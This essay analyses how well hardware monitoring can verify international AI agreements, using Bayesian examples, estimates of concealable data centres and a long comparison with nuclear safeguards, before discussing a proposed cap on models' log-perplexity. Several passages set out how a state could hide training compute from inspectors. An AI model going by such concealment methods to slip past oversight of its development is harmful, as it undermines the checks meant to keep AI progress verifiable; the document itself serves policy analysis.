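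The scenario assumes that a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research and development. The monitored projects would therefore have about 200 times as much compute for research. If better algorithms each year tripled what a given amount of compute could do, a covert project that added no chips would need nearly five years to match what the monitored projects could do at the start. If the agreement held the yearly gain to 1.5×, the covert project would need 13 years.

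The assumed size is plausible but uncertain. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, although those chips are probably spread among many separate buyers. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, said that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a covert project could not keep pace. The remaining 1% of 200 million H100-equivalents would still be two million, four times the scenario's assumption.

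The assumed covert project's 500,000 H100s, running at a quarter of their peak speed, would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about three months, a thousand times the MIRI treaty's limit. Under that treaty, a single project of this size would have the most capable new models in the world. Under Plan A, its models would matter less because the monitored projects would have much stronger ones. But this is true only if the stronger models can protect people from the weaker ones, which is doubtful for dangers such as engineered diseases.

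Critics of Plan A have focused on algorithms. In the discussion after its announcement, one commenter argued that researchers would probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted penalties for sharing such knowledge. Kokotajlo replied that the plan already includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. Another participant said that about 90% of past algorithmic progress depended on scale, which would make a breakthrough by a small group less likely. Gundlach and colleagues calculated a similar figure, 88%, but their estimate is very uncertain.

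Tom Davidson of Forethought objects to the growing stock of chips. If the agreement collapsed, companies could quickly turn all of them to the research it had held back. The MIRI treaty has a milder version of this problem, because it also lets existing chips keep running. Its drafters concede that a country that broke the treaty might be able to move quickly.

One contributor to the scenario prefers a variant called Plan A*, which would restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve at whatever pace the remaining compute allowed. He thinks that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years by itself. Such a policy would be easier to enforce than a limit on ideas, and it would leave fewer chips to misuse after a collapse. But it would gain that much time only if algorithmic progress slows sharply when compute does, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model. If small experiments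 are enough to sustain progress of even 3× a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 14-million-fold in 15 years. A capability that took 10²⁷ FLOP at the start would then take 7 × 10¹⁹, which one H100 could perform in about three days.

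## What does an unchanged hardware footprint prove?

If an analyst watches a rival's AI project for a year and finds no new buildings, no extra power lines and no sign of more chips, better algorithms could still have made the project's models much stronger. The unchanged footprint may be evidence against an advance, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often advances come with visible growth.

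### An example with invented numbers

The probabilities in this example are invented. An analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival made a breakthrough in the past year, meaning an advance that puts some dangerous capability within its reach. If the rival did, there is a 60% chance that its hardware also grew, because some breakthroughs need more chips and others don't. If it didn't, the chance is 50%, because projects buy chips for many reasons. The analyst then sees that the rival's hardware hasn't grown.

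Imagine 1,000 rivals like this one. A hundred have made a breakthrough, and 40 of those have flat hardware. Of the other 900, 450 have flat hardware. That makes 490 quiet rivals, 40 of which have made a breakthrough:

chance of a breakthrough after seeing no growth = 40 ÷ (40 + 450) ≈ 8%

A year of careful watching has moved the estimate from 10% to 8%. If breakthroughs almost always needed new hardware, so that the 0.6 became 0.95, only five of the 100 rivals with a breakthrough would have flat hardware, and the estimate would fall to 5 ÷ 455, or about 1%. The analyst's observations are the same in both cases, and the estimates differ only because of an assumption about how often breakthroughs need new hardware, which satellite images cannot check.

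The other probability, that hardware grows without a breakthrough, matters as well. The table keeps the 10% starting estimate and varies both.

| Invented case | Chance of growth with a breakthrough | Chance of growth without one | Estimate if hardware stays flat | Estimate if it grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughs often need no new chips | 0.6 | 0.5 | 8% | 12% |
| Breakthroughs almost always need new chips | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1% | 17% |
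| A company that expands nearly every year | 0.95 | 0.9 | 5% | 10% |
| A rival that can hardly buy chips | 0.15 | 0.1 | 9% | 14% |
| A state that has hardly ever built AI data centres | 0.6 | 0.05 | 4% | 57% |

The third row resembles the leading American companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so another expansion there would not be surprising. The fourth row is closer to a Chinese start-up. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes how such companies have turned to algorithms and engineering because they are short of capital and, due to export controls, short of chips. An analyst would expect their hardware to grow slowly whether or not they had found something important, so an unchanged footprint is very weak evidence that they haven't.

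It is unclear whether 0.6 or 0.95 is closer to the truth. Much of the measured gain from past algorithms came from methods that work best in large runs, which supports the higher number. But a project whose runs are already large can adopt such a method without buying more hardware. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks with what was probably a smaller training run, and Anthropic sped up without faster growth in its training compute, but both companies' total hardware was growing throughout. Hardly any leading project has had flat hardware, so there is little historical evidence of how often such projects make breakthroughs.

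Evidence from a quiet year also becomes outdated, because a breakthrough can happen later. Suppose each year brings a new 10% chance of a breakthrough and the probabilities in the first row apply every year. After two quiet years, the estimated probability that a breakthrough has happened is about 14%, higher than when the analyst started watching. With the probabilities in the second row, it stays near 1%.

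### Growth that nobody sees

The argument so far has assumed that the analyst notices every expansion. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how small a data centre can be before outsiders can no longer detect it. A site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents draws 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit into a 12-metre container. They cite one test in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below it. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But nobody in the test was trying to hide a data centre, and they think outsiders can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

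Ten thousand H100s are enough for a serious project. At a quarter of their peak speed, they could perform 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, in about ten months. A state could also split a bigger run among small sites. Scher and Thiergart describe 100,000 H100s spread over 20 data centres of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. They expect that a state that wanted to break an agreement would accept the loss of efficiency.

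Computing power can also grow inside a building that looks the same. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per watt improves about 1.6× a year. A site that replaced all its chips after two years could therefore do about 2.6 times as much computing on the same electricity. OpenAI's figures show a smaller gain in computing per watt. Over two years, its computing grew 17-fold while its power use rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts.

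An analyst might notice purchases of replacement chips. But RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that Huawei used a proxy company to obtain about 3 million chip dies from TSMC, in breach of export rules. Together, the dies provide about as much computing power as a million H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten note that public research has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. They think many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

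An unchanged footprint quickly becomes weaker evidence as the analyst misses more expansions. If breakthroughs almost always need new chips but the analyst spots only half of all expansions, seeing none lowers the estimated chance of a breakthrough from 10% to 7%, compared with 1% if the analyst spotted them all. If only the projects with a breakthrough try to hide their expansions, and half of them succeed, seeing none leaves the estimate at about 10%.

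### How the error widens

Suppose the hardware really is unchanged and the project uses the same share of it for training as before. Physical compute stays constant, but algorithmic efficiency keeps rising, by anywhere from 3× to 60× a year.

| Time since the last good estimate | Effective compute at 3× a year | Effective compute at 60× a year | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3× | 2.8× | 2 |
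| 6 months | 1.7× | 7.7× | 4.5 |
| 1 year | 3× | 60× | 20 |
| 2 years | 9× | 3,600× | 400 |

After a year of unchanged hardware, the analyst's estimate of the project's effective compute spans a 20-fold range. A power estimate that may be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction spans a twofold range. Uncertainty about algorithms exceeds that range after about three months, and better photographs do not reduce this uncertainty.

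A tenfold rise in effective compute adds roughly 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a project with unchanged hardware could gain between 7 and 27 points in a year. GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview are about 11 points apart. An analyst who knew only that the hardware was flat therefore couldn't tell whether the project had gained less than that gap or more than twice as much.

The range is narrower for an analyst who knows the rival's position. With annual gains of 3× to 6× for a leader, or 10× to 20× for a follower, the high estimate after a year is only twice the low one. But a state that worries about a secret breakthrough can't be sure of that position, because it fears that a supposed follower has become a leader. Research may also slow when the supply of chips stops growing, in which case even 3× could be too high. The analyst gets a new starting point whenever the rival releases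 a model that outsiders can test, although the rival may already have better models that it hasn't released.

### What a fixed stock of chips still limits

The best argument for monitoring hardware is that the number of chips limits how many copies of a model a project can run after training it, since each copy occupies chips.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates this limit for GPT-5. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for roughly 10²⁵ FLOP a day. Generating one token probably takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT usage figures suggest about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI's median estimate is 19 trillion.

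They then asked how many tokens equal a day of human work. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a person's day of work, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, they estimated 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. These workers can do only the tasks that GPT-5 can do.

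The estimate scales with the number of chips. A project that uses 10,000 H100-equivalents to run a similar model could have about 150,000 digital workers, though the estimate ranges from 8,000 to 6 million. Even with a range this wide, an outsider can work out a ceiling from the hardware.

The ceiling is lower if the model has to reason at length to perform well. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the developer can at first use the model on only 1% as many tasks. The 150,000 workers would become 1,500. Better algorithms raise the ceiling. If they keep cutting running costs by about 3× a year, as the price data of Gundlach and colleagues suggest, the same hardware would support about three times as many copies after a year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a 2025 scenario, predicts that by the end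 of 2027 a leading company could run a million superintelligent copies, each thinking at 50 times human speed, on 6% of its computing power. If so, the number of copies would no longer be much of a limit for any large company.

Hardware also limits experiments. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. The project with 10,000 chips would need all of them for ten months to finish one GPT-5-sized run. It could test nothing else in that time, and if the run failed, it would have lost most of a year.

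RAND compares chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many of them, test many designs or lower its costs through volume. By the same reasoning, a country with a tenth of the chips may match its rival's best model, but it will have fewer developers at the frontier and fewer AI systems in use across its economy. RAND expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025. They didn't on Epoch AI's index, but the argument about scale doesn't depend on that forecast.

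Scher and Thiergart add that an agreement that covers only the strongest systems at any given time could perhaps focus on the projects with the most compute, since better algorithms help those projects too.

### One copy or millions

How reassuring these limits are depends on the capability the observer fears. One copy of a trained model may be enough to find a serious flaw in a widely used program, or to help a small group design a dangerous pathogen. A trained model can run on a few chips, so an unchanged hardware footprint is no evidence that nobody is using one this way.

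Other uses, such as replacing most of a state's office workers or reading and answering the messages of a whole population, would require running millions of copies of an AI system all day. With 10,000 chips and a GPT-5-like model, a state would need about a 48-fold gain in efficiency to run 7 million digital workers, which would take three and a half years at 3× a year. An unchanged footprint is therefore fairly strong evidence that a state is not running AI at this scale. Even a major algorithmic advance would leave the project short of chips for some time, and building the missing data centres would take months and be visible to satellites.

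Automated AI research falls in between. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI laboratories have around 10,000 staff in total. If digital workers could do their jobs, 150,000 of them on a 10,000-chip site would outnumber that workforce 15 to 1. *The Closing Window* treats models that can automate AI research as especially worrying because they could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. The digital workers would still compete for chips with their own experiments. How much that would slow them depends on how well researchers can substitute for compute, which is unsettled. Flat hardware therefore offers some reassurance if research needs large experiments, but very little otherwise.

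### Missed breakthroughs and false alarms

These uncertainties matter most to a government that might act on its estimate. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, at the extreme, by bombing its data centres. This deterrence works only if rivals can recognise such a bid.

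AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two ways a country could misjudge a rival's AI progress. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and attack, when China was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or American intelligence might miss a powerful new model architecture because the hardware hadn't changed. The article's example of a surprise is DeepSeek-R1, which shocked financial markets and, by their own account, senior American officials. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the assumption that great powers will have a clear view of each other's progress. R1 is an imperfect example, though, because DeepSeek had published a detailed report on the model behind it, including the chip-hours, the month before, and officials could have gotten some of the warning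 from that report.

Suppose a government raises the alarm whenever a rival's hardware grows. Among the 1,000 rivals in the first invented case, it would raise 510 alarms, 450 of them false, and miss 40 of the 100 breakthroughs. If breakthroughs almost always needed new chips, it would miss only five, but it would still raise 450 false alarms. The number of false alarms depends on how often rivals expand their hardware for ordinary reasons, which is common.

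Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI computing serves smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video generation and research in biology. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) relays an investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, which cited Chinese news reports that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources were unused. An analyst who read that boom as a sprint towards superintelligence would have been wrong. An analyst could also miss a project that moved into an idle data centre, because it would need no new construction, though the extra heat might reveal it. Power records can be misread too. Koopmanschap and Barten mention 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts, whose steady draw resembles that of a data centre.

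*Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges the danger of attacking data centres that only run consumer services, and warns that rumours alone can spread fear. AI Frontiers doubts that either government would identify such data centres accurately and in time. A rival that feared sabotage would have reason to understate its progress, and each side might feel pressure to strike first.

How much evidence a government needs before attacking depends on which mistake it fears more. If it thinks a missed breakthrough is 20 times as bad as a needless attack, it should attack whenever the chance of a breakthrough exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. In the first case, the estimate after a quiet year is 8%, so this government would attack a rival whose hardware hadn't changed. Monitoring hardware would prevent the attack only if breakthroughs nearly always needed new chips and analysts were sure to see those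 chips. A government that thought the two mistakes equally bad would wait until the chance passed 50%. In the table, only a sudden build-up by a state that had hardly ever built AI data centres would raise the estimate that high.

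## What does the counting of nuclear material show about hidden skill in design?

Nuclear inspectors judged what a state could build by what it possessed long before anyone tried to do this with AI. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can weigh. Weighing this material does not measure the skill that goes into the weapon's design. Proposals for AI treaties often compare chips with nuclear material, so the inspectors' record is a test of what counting an input can achieve.

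### Counting kilograms

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), set up in 1957, checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert material from their power stations and fuel plants. Operators record how much material enters and leaves each plant. Inspectors compare these records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras as a further check.

The two sets of figures never match exactly, because some material sticks in the equipment and every instrument has an error. To decide how much missing material should alarm them, inspectors use the "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines in its 2022 glossary as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium and at least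 20% of highly enriched uranium. For less enriched uranium, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235.

Inspectors also need to notice a diversion while other governments can still react, so the agency estimates how long a well-prepared state would take to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. The estimates are seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for their compounds, one to three months for material in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

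### How much a bomb needs

How much nuclear material a bomb needs depends on who designs it. In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons*, Cochran and Paine (1995), who worked for the American environmental group the Natural Resources Defense Council, argued that the agency's figures were far too high. The agency had acknowledged that nuclear-weapon states could use highly sophisticated techniques to build bombs with much less, but called these "special cases that need not be considered here". Cochran and Paine answered that American designers had known the techniques since the late 1940s and early 1950s, and that the key information was by then in the open literature.

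They estimated how many kilograms of nuclear material are needed for explosions of different sizes at three levels of technical skill. A kiloton (kt) is the energy released by a thousand tons of high explosive.

| Explosive yield | Plutonium, low skill | Plutonium, medium | Plutonium, high | Enriched uranium, low skill | Enriched uranium, medium | Enriched uranium, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
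| 1 kt | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 5 kt | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 11 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 10 kt | 5 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| 20 kt | 6 | 3.5 | 3 | 16 | 9 | 5 |

The Nagasaki bomb, with 6.1 kg of plutonium and a yield of 20 kt, falls on the low-skill line. By their estimate, the same design with 3 kg would still have produced 1 kt, enough to cause severe blast damage across about 40 city blocks. In 1951 the United States tested two devices that yielded about 1 kt each, one with 1 to 2 kg of plutonium and the other with 5 to 6 kg of highly enriched uranium.

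Cochran and Paine wanted the agency to cut its figures to about an eighth, or 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. Design skill accounts for only part of that reduction, since the best designs in the table need a half to a third as much material as the crudest at a given yield. The rest comes from treating a 1 kt explosion as dangerous enough to matter and from dropping the allowance for material lost in manufacture.

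Analysts who agree on how much plutonium a country has can still differ severalfold on how many bombs it could make, depending on how much plutonium they assume each bomb needs. In 1994 the CIA thought that North Korea had separated 8 to 9 kg of plutonium, enough for one or two bombs. Cochran and Paine wrote that, with better designs, the same plutonium might have made five or more.

The agency did not dispute the physics. Its spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an article that Cochran and Paine reprint, that the agency had known for some time that the figures were too high, and that its member states set them. In its formal reply, the agency said that repeated reviews had considered the mass of material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspections, and had not found enough reason to change the figures. It added that inspectors have some chance of detecting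 the diversion of any amount, so 8 kg is not a cutoff for detection.

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, likewise explains that a bomb can be made with less material than this figure. In practice, the figure determines how often inspectors must visit. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, and if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often.

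That defence describes the figure reasonably, but the figure can still do harm. Cochran and Paine imagine a fuel plant that handles 700 kg of plutonium a year. About 15 kg a year stays behind in its sealed equipment, where operators can measure it only to within about 10%. The uncertainty comes close to the agency's figure only after five years, when 75 kg has built up and 10% of it is 7.5 kg. With a limit of 1 kg, inspectors would have to demand a shutdown and a clean-out within the first year. In the four years between, the operator could hide several bombs' worth of plutonium within the measurement error.

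Others objected to the proposal itself. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos for two decades, doubted that terrorist groups could build such efficient bombs and called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". An official of a company that extracts plutonium from nuclear waste said the new instruments would be too expensive for anyone to install, and suspected that the real aim was to close her industry. The agency's spokesman thought its $68 million inspection budget could easily double. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, suggested a compromise of 4 kg or somewhat less. The agency kept its figures, and the 2022 glossary still lists 8 kg and 25 kg.

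### A plant that fits in a school cafeteria

A secret weapons programme has no material accounts to inspect, so outsiders look for its production plant. This search is a closer parallel to monitoring AI, because the size of the plant depends on the production method. A better enrichment method lets a smaller plant produce the same amount of enriched uranium, much as a better algorithm lets a smaller data centre train an equally capable model.

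During the Second World War, the United States built a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion. Compressors push uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter isotope crosses slightly more easily. Each stage raises the proportion of uranium-235 by at most 0.4%, so the plant needed a great many stages. According to a history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information, the main plant had 54 joined four-storey buildings in a U almost half a mile long. It employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak, and by 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to R. Scott Kemp, who studies nuclear proliferation at MIT and is quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025).

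A gas centrifuge spins the gas in a cylinder so fast that the heavier isotope collects near the wall. Each stage raises the proportion of uranium-235 by 20% to 50%, so far fewer stages are needed. In the same passage, Kemp describes a plant that could enrich uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it for as little as $20 million in 2014. Oak Ridge had to supply more than one bomb a year, so comparing the two plants exaggerates the saving.

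A comparison by floor area is fairer. In an article for Physics Today (2008), Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Kemp write that a diffusion plant uses 10,000 watts per square metre and a centrifuge plant about 160, roughly the same as a food-service business. Infrared cameras can't pick out a building that gives off so little heat, and from outside it may look like any other factory. Most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so hardly any gas leaks out, too little to detect from more than a few kilometres away. Wood, Glaser and Kemp conclude that searching for a hidden plant is impractical unless its location is already known.

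Older methods of making nuclear material left observers much more evidence than centrifuges do. Krypton-85, a radioactive gas, forms in reactors in proportion to the plutonium they make, and it escapes into the air when a plant dissolves the spent fuel to extract that plutonium. A reader commenting on *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) wrote that American analysts used the gas in the early 1950s to estimate Soviet plutonium production, supposedly to within 5%. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, replied that CIA analysts had found an unknown diffusion plant from a photograph of an electrical station near Sverdlovsk, published in a Soviet magazine. They worked out from the switchboard that a great deal of electricity was going somewhere they couldn't identify. A centrifuge plant's electricity use would not have stood out in this way.

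The centrifuge required no scientific discovery that outsiders could have watched for. By autumn 1942, another OSTI history recounts, Jesse Beams's experimental centrifuge at the University of Virginia achieved only 60% of the predicted separation, and a full-scale version vibrated violently and kept breaking its motors, shafts and bearings. That November, officials chose diffusion and the electromagnetic method for the full-scale plants. In the early 1950s, Gernot Zippe and other captured Austrian scientists made centrifuges reliable in the Soviet Union with three fairly simple engineering changes. Kemp concluded, Wellerstein reports, that all the necessary engineering predated the wartime project.

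The United States could therefore have built much smaller plants for years, but didn't know it. Kemp (2009), in *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*, writes that the country learned of the Soviet advances from spies, five years after deciding that centrifuges couldn't compete with its diffusion plants. A government that judges a rival's algorithms by what its own researchers have achieved could be surprised in the same way.

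American officials then tried to contain the method by classifying centrifuge research from 1960, but the important work had happened abroad, and European researchers could carry on. The Atomic Energy Commission (1965), which ran the American nuclear programme, wrote to the White House about the use of centrifuges for secret weapons production. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concludes from the history of centrifuges in twenty countries that nearly any state can now build basic ones without foreign help or export-controlled materials. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that the remaining obstacle is running a research programme well, which Libya and possibly Iraq failed to do. He would focus more on why states want nuclear weapons and less on controlling the technology. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* praises his research but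 doubts that one article will settle a question that has divided American experts since 1945.

Declared centrifuge plants are also difficult to monitor. Wood, Glaser and Kemp point out that a plant built to fuel a single commercial reactor has enough capacity to make material for dozens of weapons a year, and that its operators could switch to weapons material within days, perhaps before other governments could respond. Walker and Goldston (2017), in *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, simulated the misuse of large modern plants and found that it is difficult for inspectors to detect in time.

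### Iraq's calutrons

Iraq hid a large nuclear weapons programme. Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors regularly visited its two research reactors, but the weapons work ran separately. After the war, UN inspectors found a factory for electromagnetic isotope separation, which uses machines called calutrons to sort isotopes by weight with a strong magnetic field. American scientists had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb. They value the programme at $5 billion to $10 billion and put its staff at 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, more than twice the wartime workforce of the Oak Ridge diffusion plant.

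According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, Americans had discounted calutrons because their own had been slow and inefficient in the 1940s. Most experts thought Iraq was pursuing centrifuges, but it was pursuing both. The Los Angeles Times (1991) described calutrons as so costly and old that proliferation experts had "virtually overlooked" them. American intelligence officials learned only in June 1991 that the calutrons had escaped both detection and allied bombing. At least one outsider, Gsponer (2001), says in *Iraq's calutrons* that he had concluded in 1979 that Iraq intended to use the method.

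Analysts in this case didn't recognise an inefficient method because they assumed that Iraq would choose an efficient one, not because of any hidden skill. An analyst of AI could make a similar mistake by looking only for big sites full of the newest chips. A state that combined many older chips inefficiently would have a larger footprint than necessary, but someone would still have to realise what it was for.

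The IAEA's inspectors had concentrated on material that states declared. After undeclared sites were discovered, the agency began a programme in 1993 to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access. A treaty on AI that only audited registered data centres would have a similar gap, because it would leave unregistered ones unchecked.

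### Which parts of the comparison carry over to chips

An analyst divides a state's kilograms of nuclear material by the kilograms needed per bomb, or multiplies a project's FLOP by its algorithmic efficiency. In both fields, inspectors can measure the first number, but the second depends on skill, which they have to guess. If they underestimate that skill, they will also inspect too rarely. If algorithms become three times as efficient, a seven-week training run takes just over two weeks, so inspectors have to come three times as often to catch it in progress.

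The two cases otherwise differ, mostly in ways that make compute-based monitoring harder. Fissile material has a physical minimum, because too small a mass can't sustain a chain reaction however well the designer arranges it. In the early 1960s the United States had a small battlefield weapon, the Davy Crockett, with a yield equal to only 22 tons of high explosive. Its core probably still contained several pounds of plutonium, according to a *New York Times* article that Cochran and Paine reprint. The IAEA could therefore lower its plutonium figure to about 1 kg and probably leave it there. Each AI capability may also require a minimum amount of training compute, but nobody knows what it is, so no compute limit can be final.

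Better bomb design also saved plutonium slowly, and in small amounts, compared with the compute that better algorithms save in AI. Cochran and Paine estimate that a kiloton explosion needed 3 kg of plutonium with the Nagasaki design and 1 to 2 kg in the tests of 1951. Even a threefold saving over those six years would be only 1.2× a year. By their estimates, the best designs of 1995 needed about as much plutonium as the 1951 tests, so little room for savings remained. Algorithms that improve 3× a year, near the bottom of the published range, would cut the compute needed for a given capability 729-fold in six years. A fixed compute limit therefore allows more capability every year, whereas an outdated significant quantity stays wrong by the same factor.

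The move from diffusion to centrifuges was a much bigger jump, about 60-fold in power per square metre. Algorithmic progress of 3× a year produces a change of that size in under four years. Nuclear inspectors have had more than half a century to adjust to the centrifuge and still find it difficult.

Nuclear monitors could also detect weapons tests. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* describes a massive American intelligence effort to follow the Soviet project, especially its uranium supply. According to a CIA study, the agency's analysts still failed to predict the first Soviet test in 1949, but the explosion corrected their estimate. Detection wasn't perfect, and in 1963 Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would need. By contrast, an AI developer can test a model inside its own building with no outward sign. Anthropic's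 staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. An analyst who has misjudged a rival's algorithms may not find out until the rival releases something.

Stolen designs spread slowly when the recipient still has to build the machines. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge blueprints while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s, and later sold designs and parts to Iran and Libya. Iran received its first blueprints in 1987 and did not test a complete chain of 164 machines until April 2006, according to Physics Today. That delay left time for non-government sources to reveal the programme in 2002. A developer that already has chips can use a copied algorithm in its next training run, perhaps three months later, which would leave almost no time for outsiders to find out.

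Free copying does help observers, because anyone with some chips can train a small model with a published method and measure how much compute it saves. Bomb designs are secret, so Cochran had to combine his own calculations with government documents and conversations with weapons experts who did not want to be named. Tests of published methods give a fair idea of what a follower relying on public research can do, but not of what a leader can do with methods it keeps secret.

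Material accounting also depends on the fact that plutonium doesn't disappear. An inspector who arrives a year late can still weigh what is left and find 8 kg missing. Inspectors can't measure what a chip did last month, so they have to rely on records kept at the time. Plutonium's persistence also makes it a lasting danger once diverted, because a state can store it for decades without using any power. A state running millions of copies of an AI model has to keep its chips switched on, which continuously produces heat.

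The main advantage of compute-based monitoring over nuclear controls is that advanced AI chips come from so few factories that governments can count many of them at the source, whereas Kemp is pessimistic about nuclear controls because a state can make simple centrifuges itself. How long this advantage lasts depends partly on algorithms, because every gain in efficiency lets a project make do with fewer or older chips. Kemp says the technical barrier to making centrifuges was real when the United States designed its controls in the 1950s, but ordinary manufacturing had removed it by the end of the 1980s.

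## Can capability be measured directly instead of inferred from chips?

If outsiders could measure a trained model directly, they would not have to guess how good its developer's algorithms are, because the result reflects the algorithms as well as the chips. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for one such measurement. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants AI companies to track how well their models predict text, publish the scores and agree on limits tied to them.

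### Scoring a model by how well it predicts

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, and log-perplexity measures how well it has learned to. Testers take text that the model has never seen and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Suppose a model gave probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10% to three correct tokens in a row. The natural logarithms are −0.11, −0.69 and −2.30, and the log-perplexity is the negative of their average, 1.03. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score 0. The typical probability this model gave to the correct token is e^(−1.03), or about 36%.

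OpenAI reports its scores on its own internal code because it relies on them most to judge its pretraining. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test data as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of training. The last column assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki links to the score | Typical probability of the right token |
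|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| OpenAI's best models of 2026 | below 0.8 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics | over 45% |
| No model yet | 0.68 to 0.7 | Unknown | about 50% |

Pachocki argues that this one number has tracked the main source of new abilities for years, while benchmarks have come and gone. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year. When it moved to a model that scored about 0.76, it started getting groundbreaking results one after another. He thinks AI systems could make similar progress in pretraining research as early as 2027 by finding simple improvements that people have overlooked. He expects further large changes between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be.

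He therefore proposes a score that no company would exceed until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to the tools that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Later limits would work the same way. The proposal is still an outline, and PYMNTS notes that he set neither a first limit nor a date.

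Unlike a compute threshold, a limit of this kind would not let models get better as algorithms and data improve. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thinks the measure is a much better basis for pacing AI development than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

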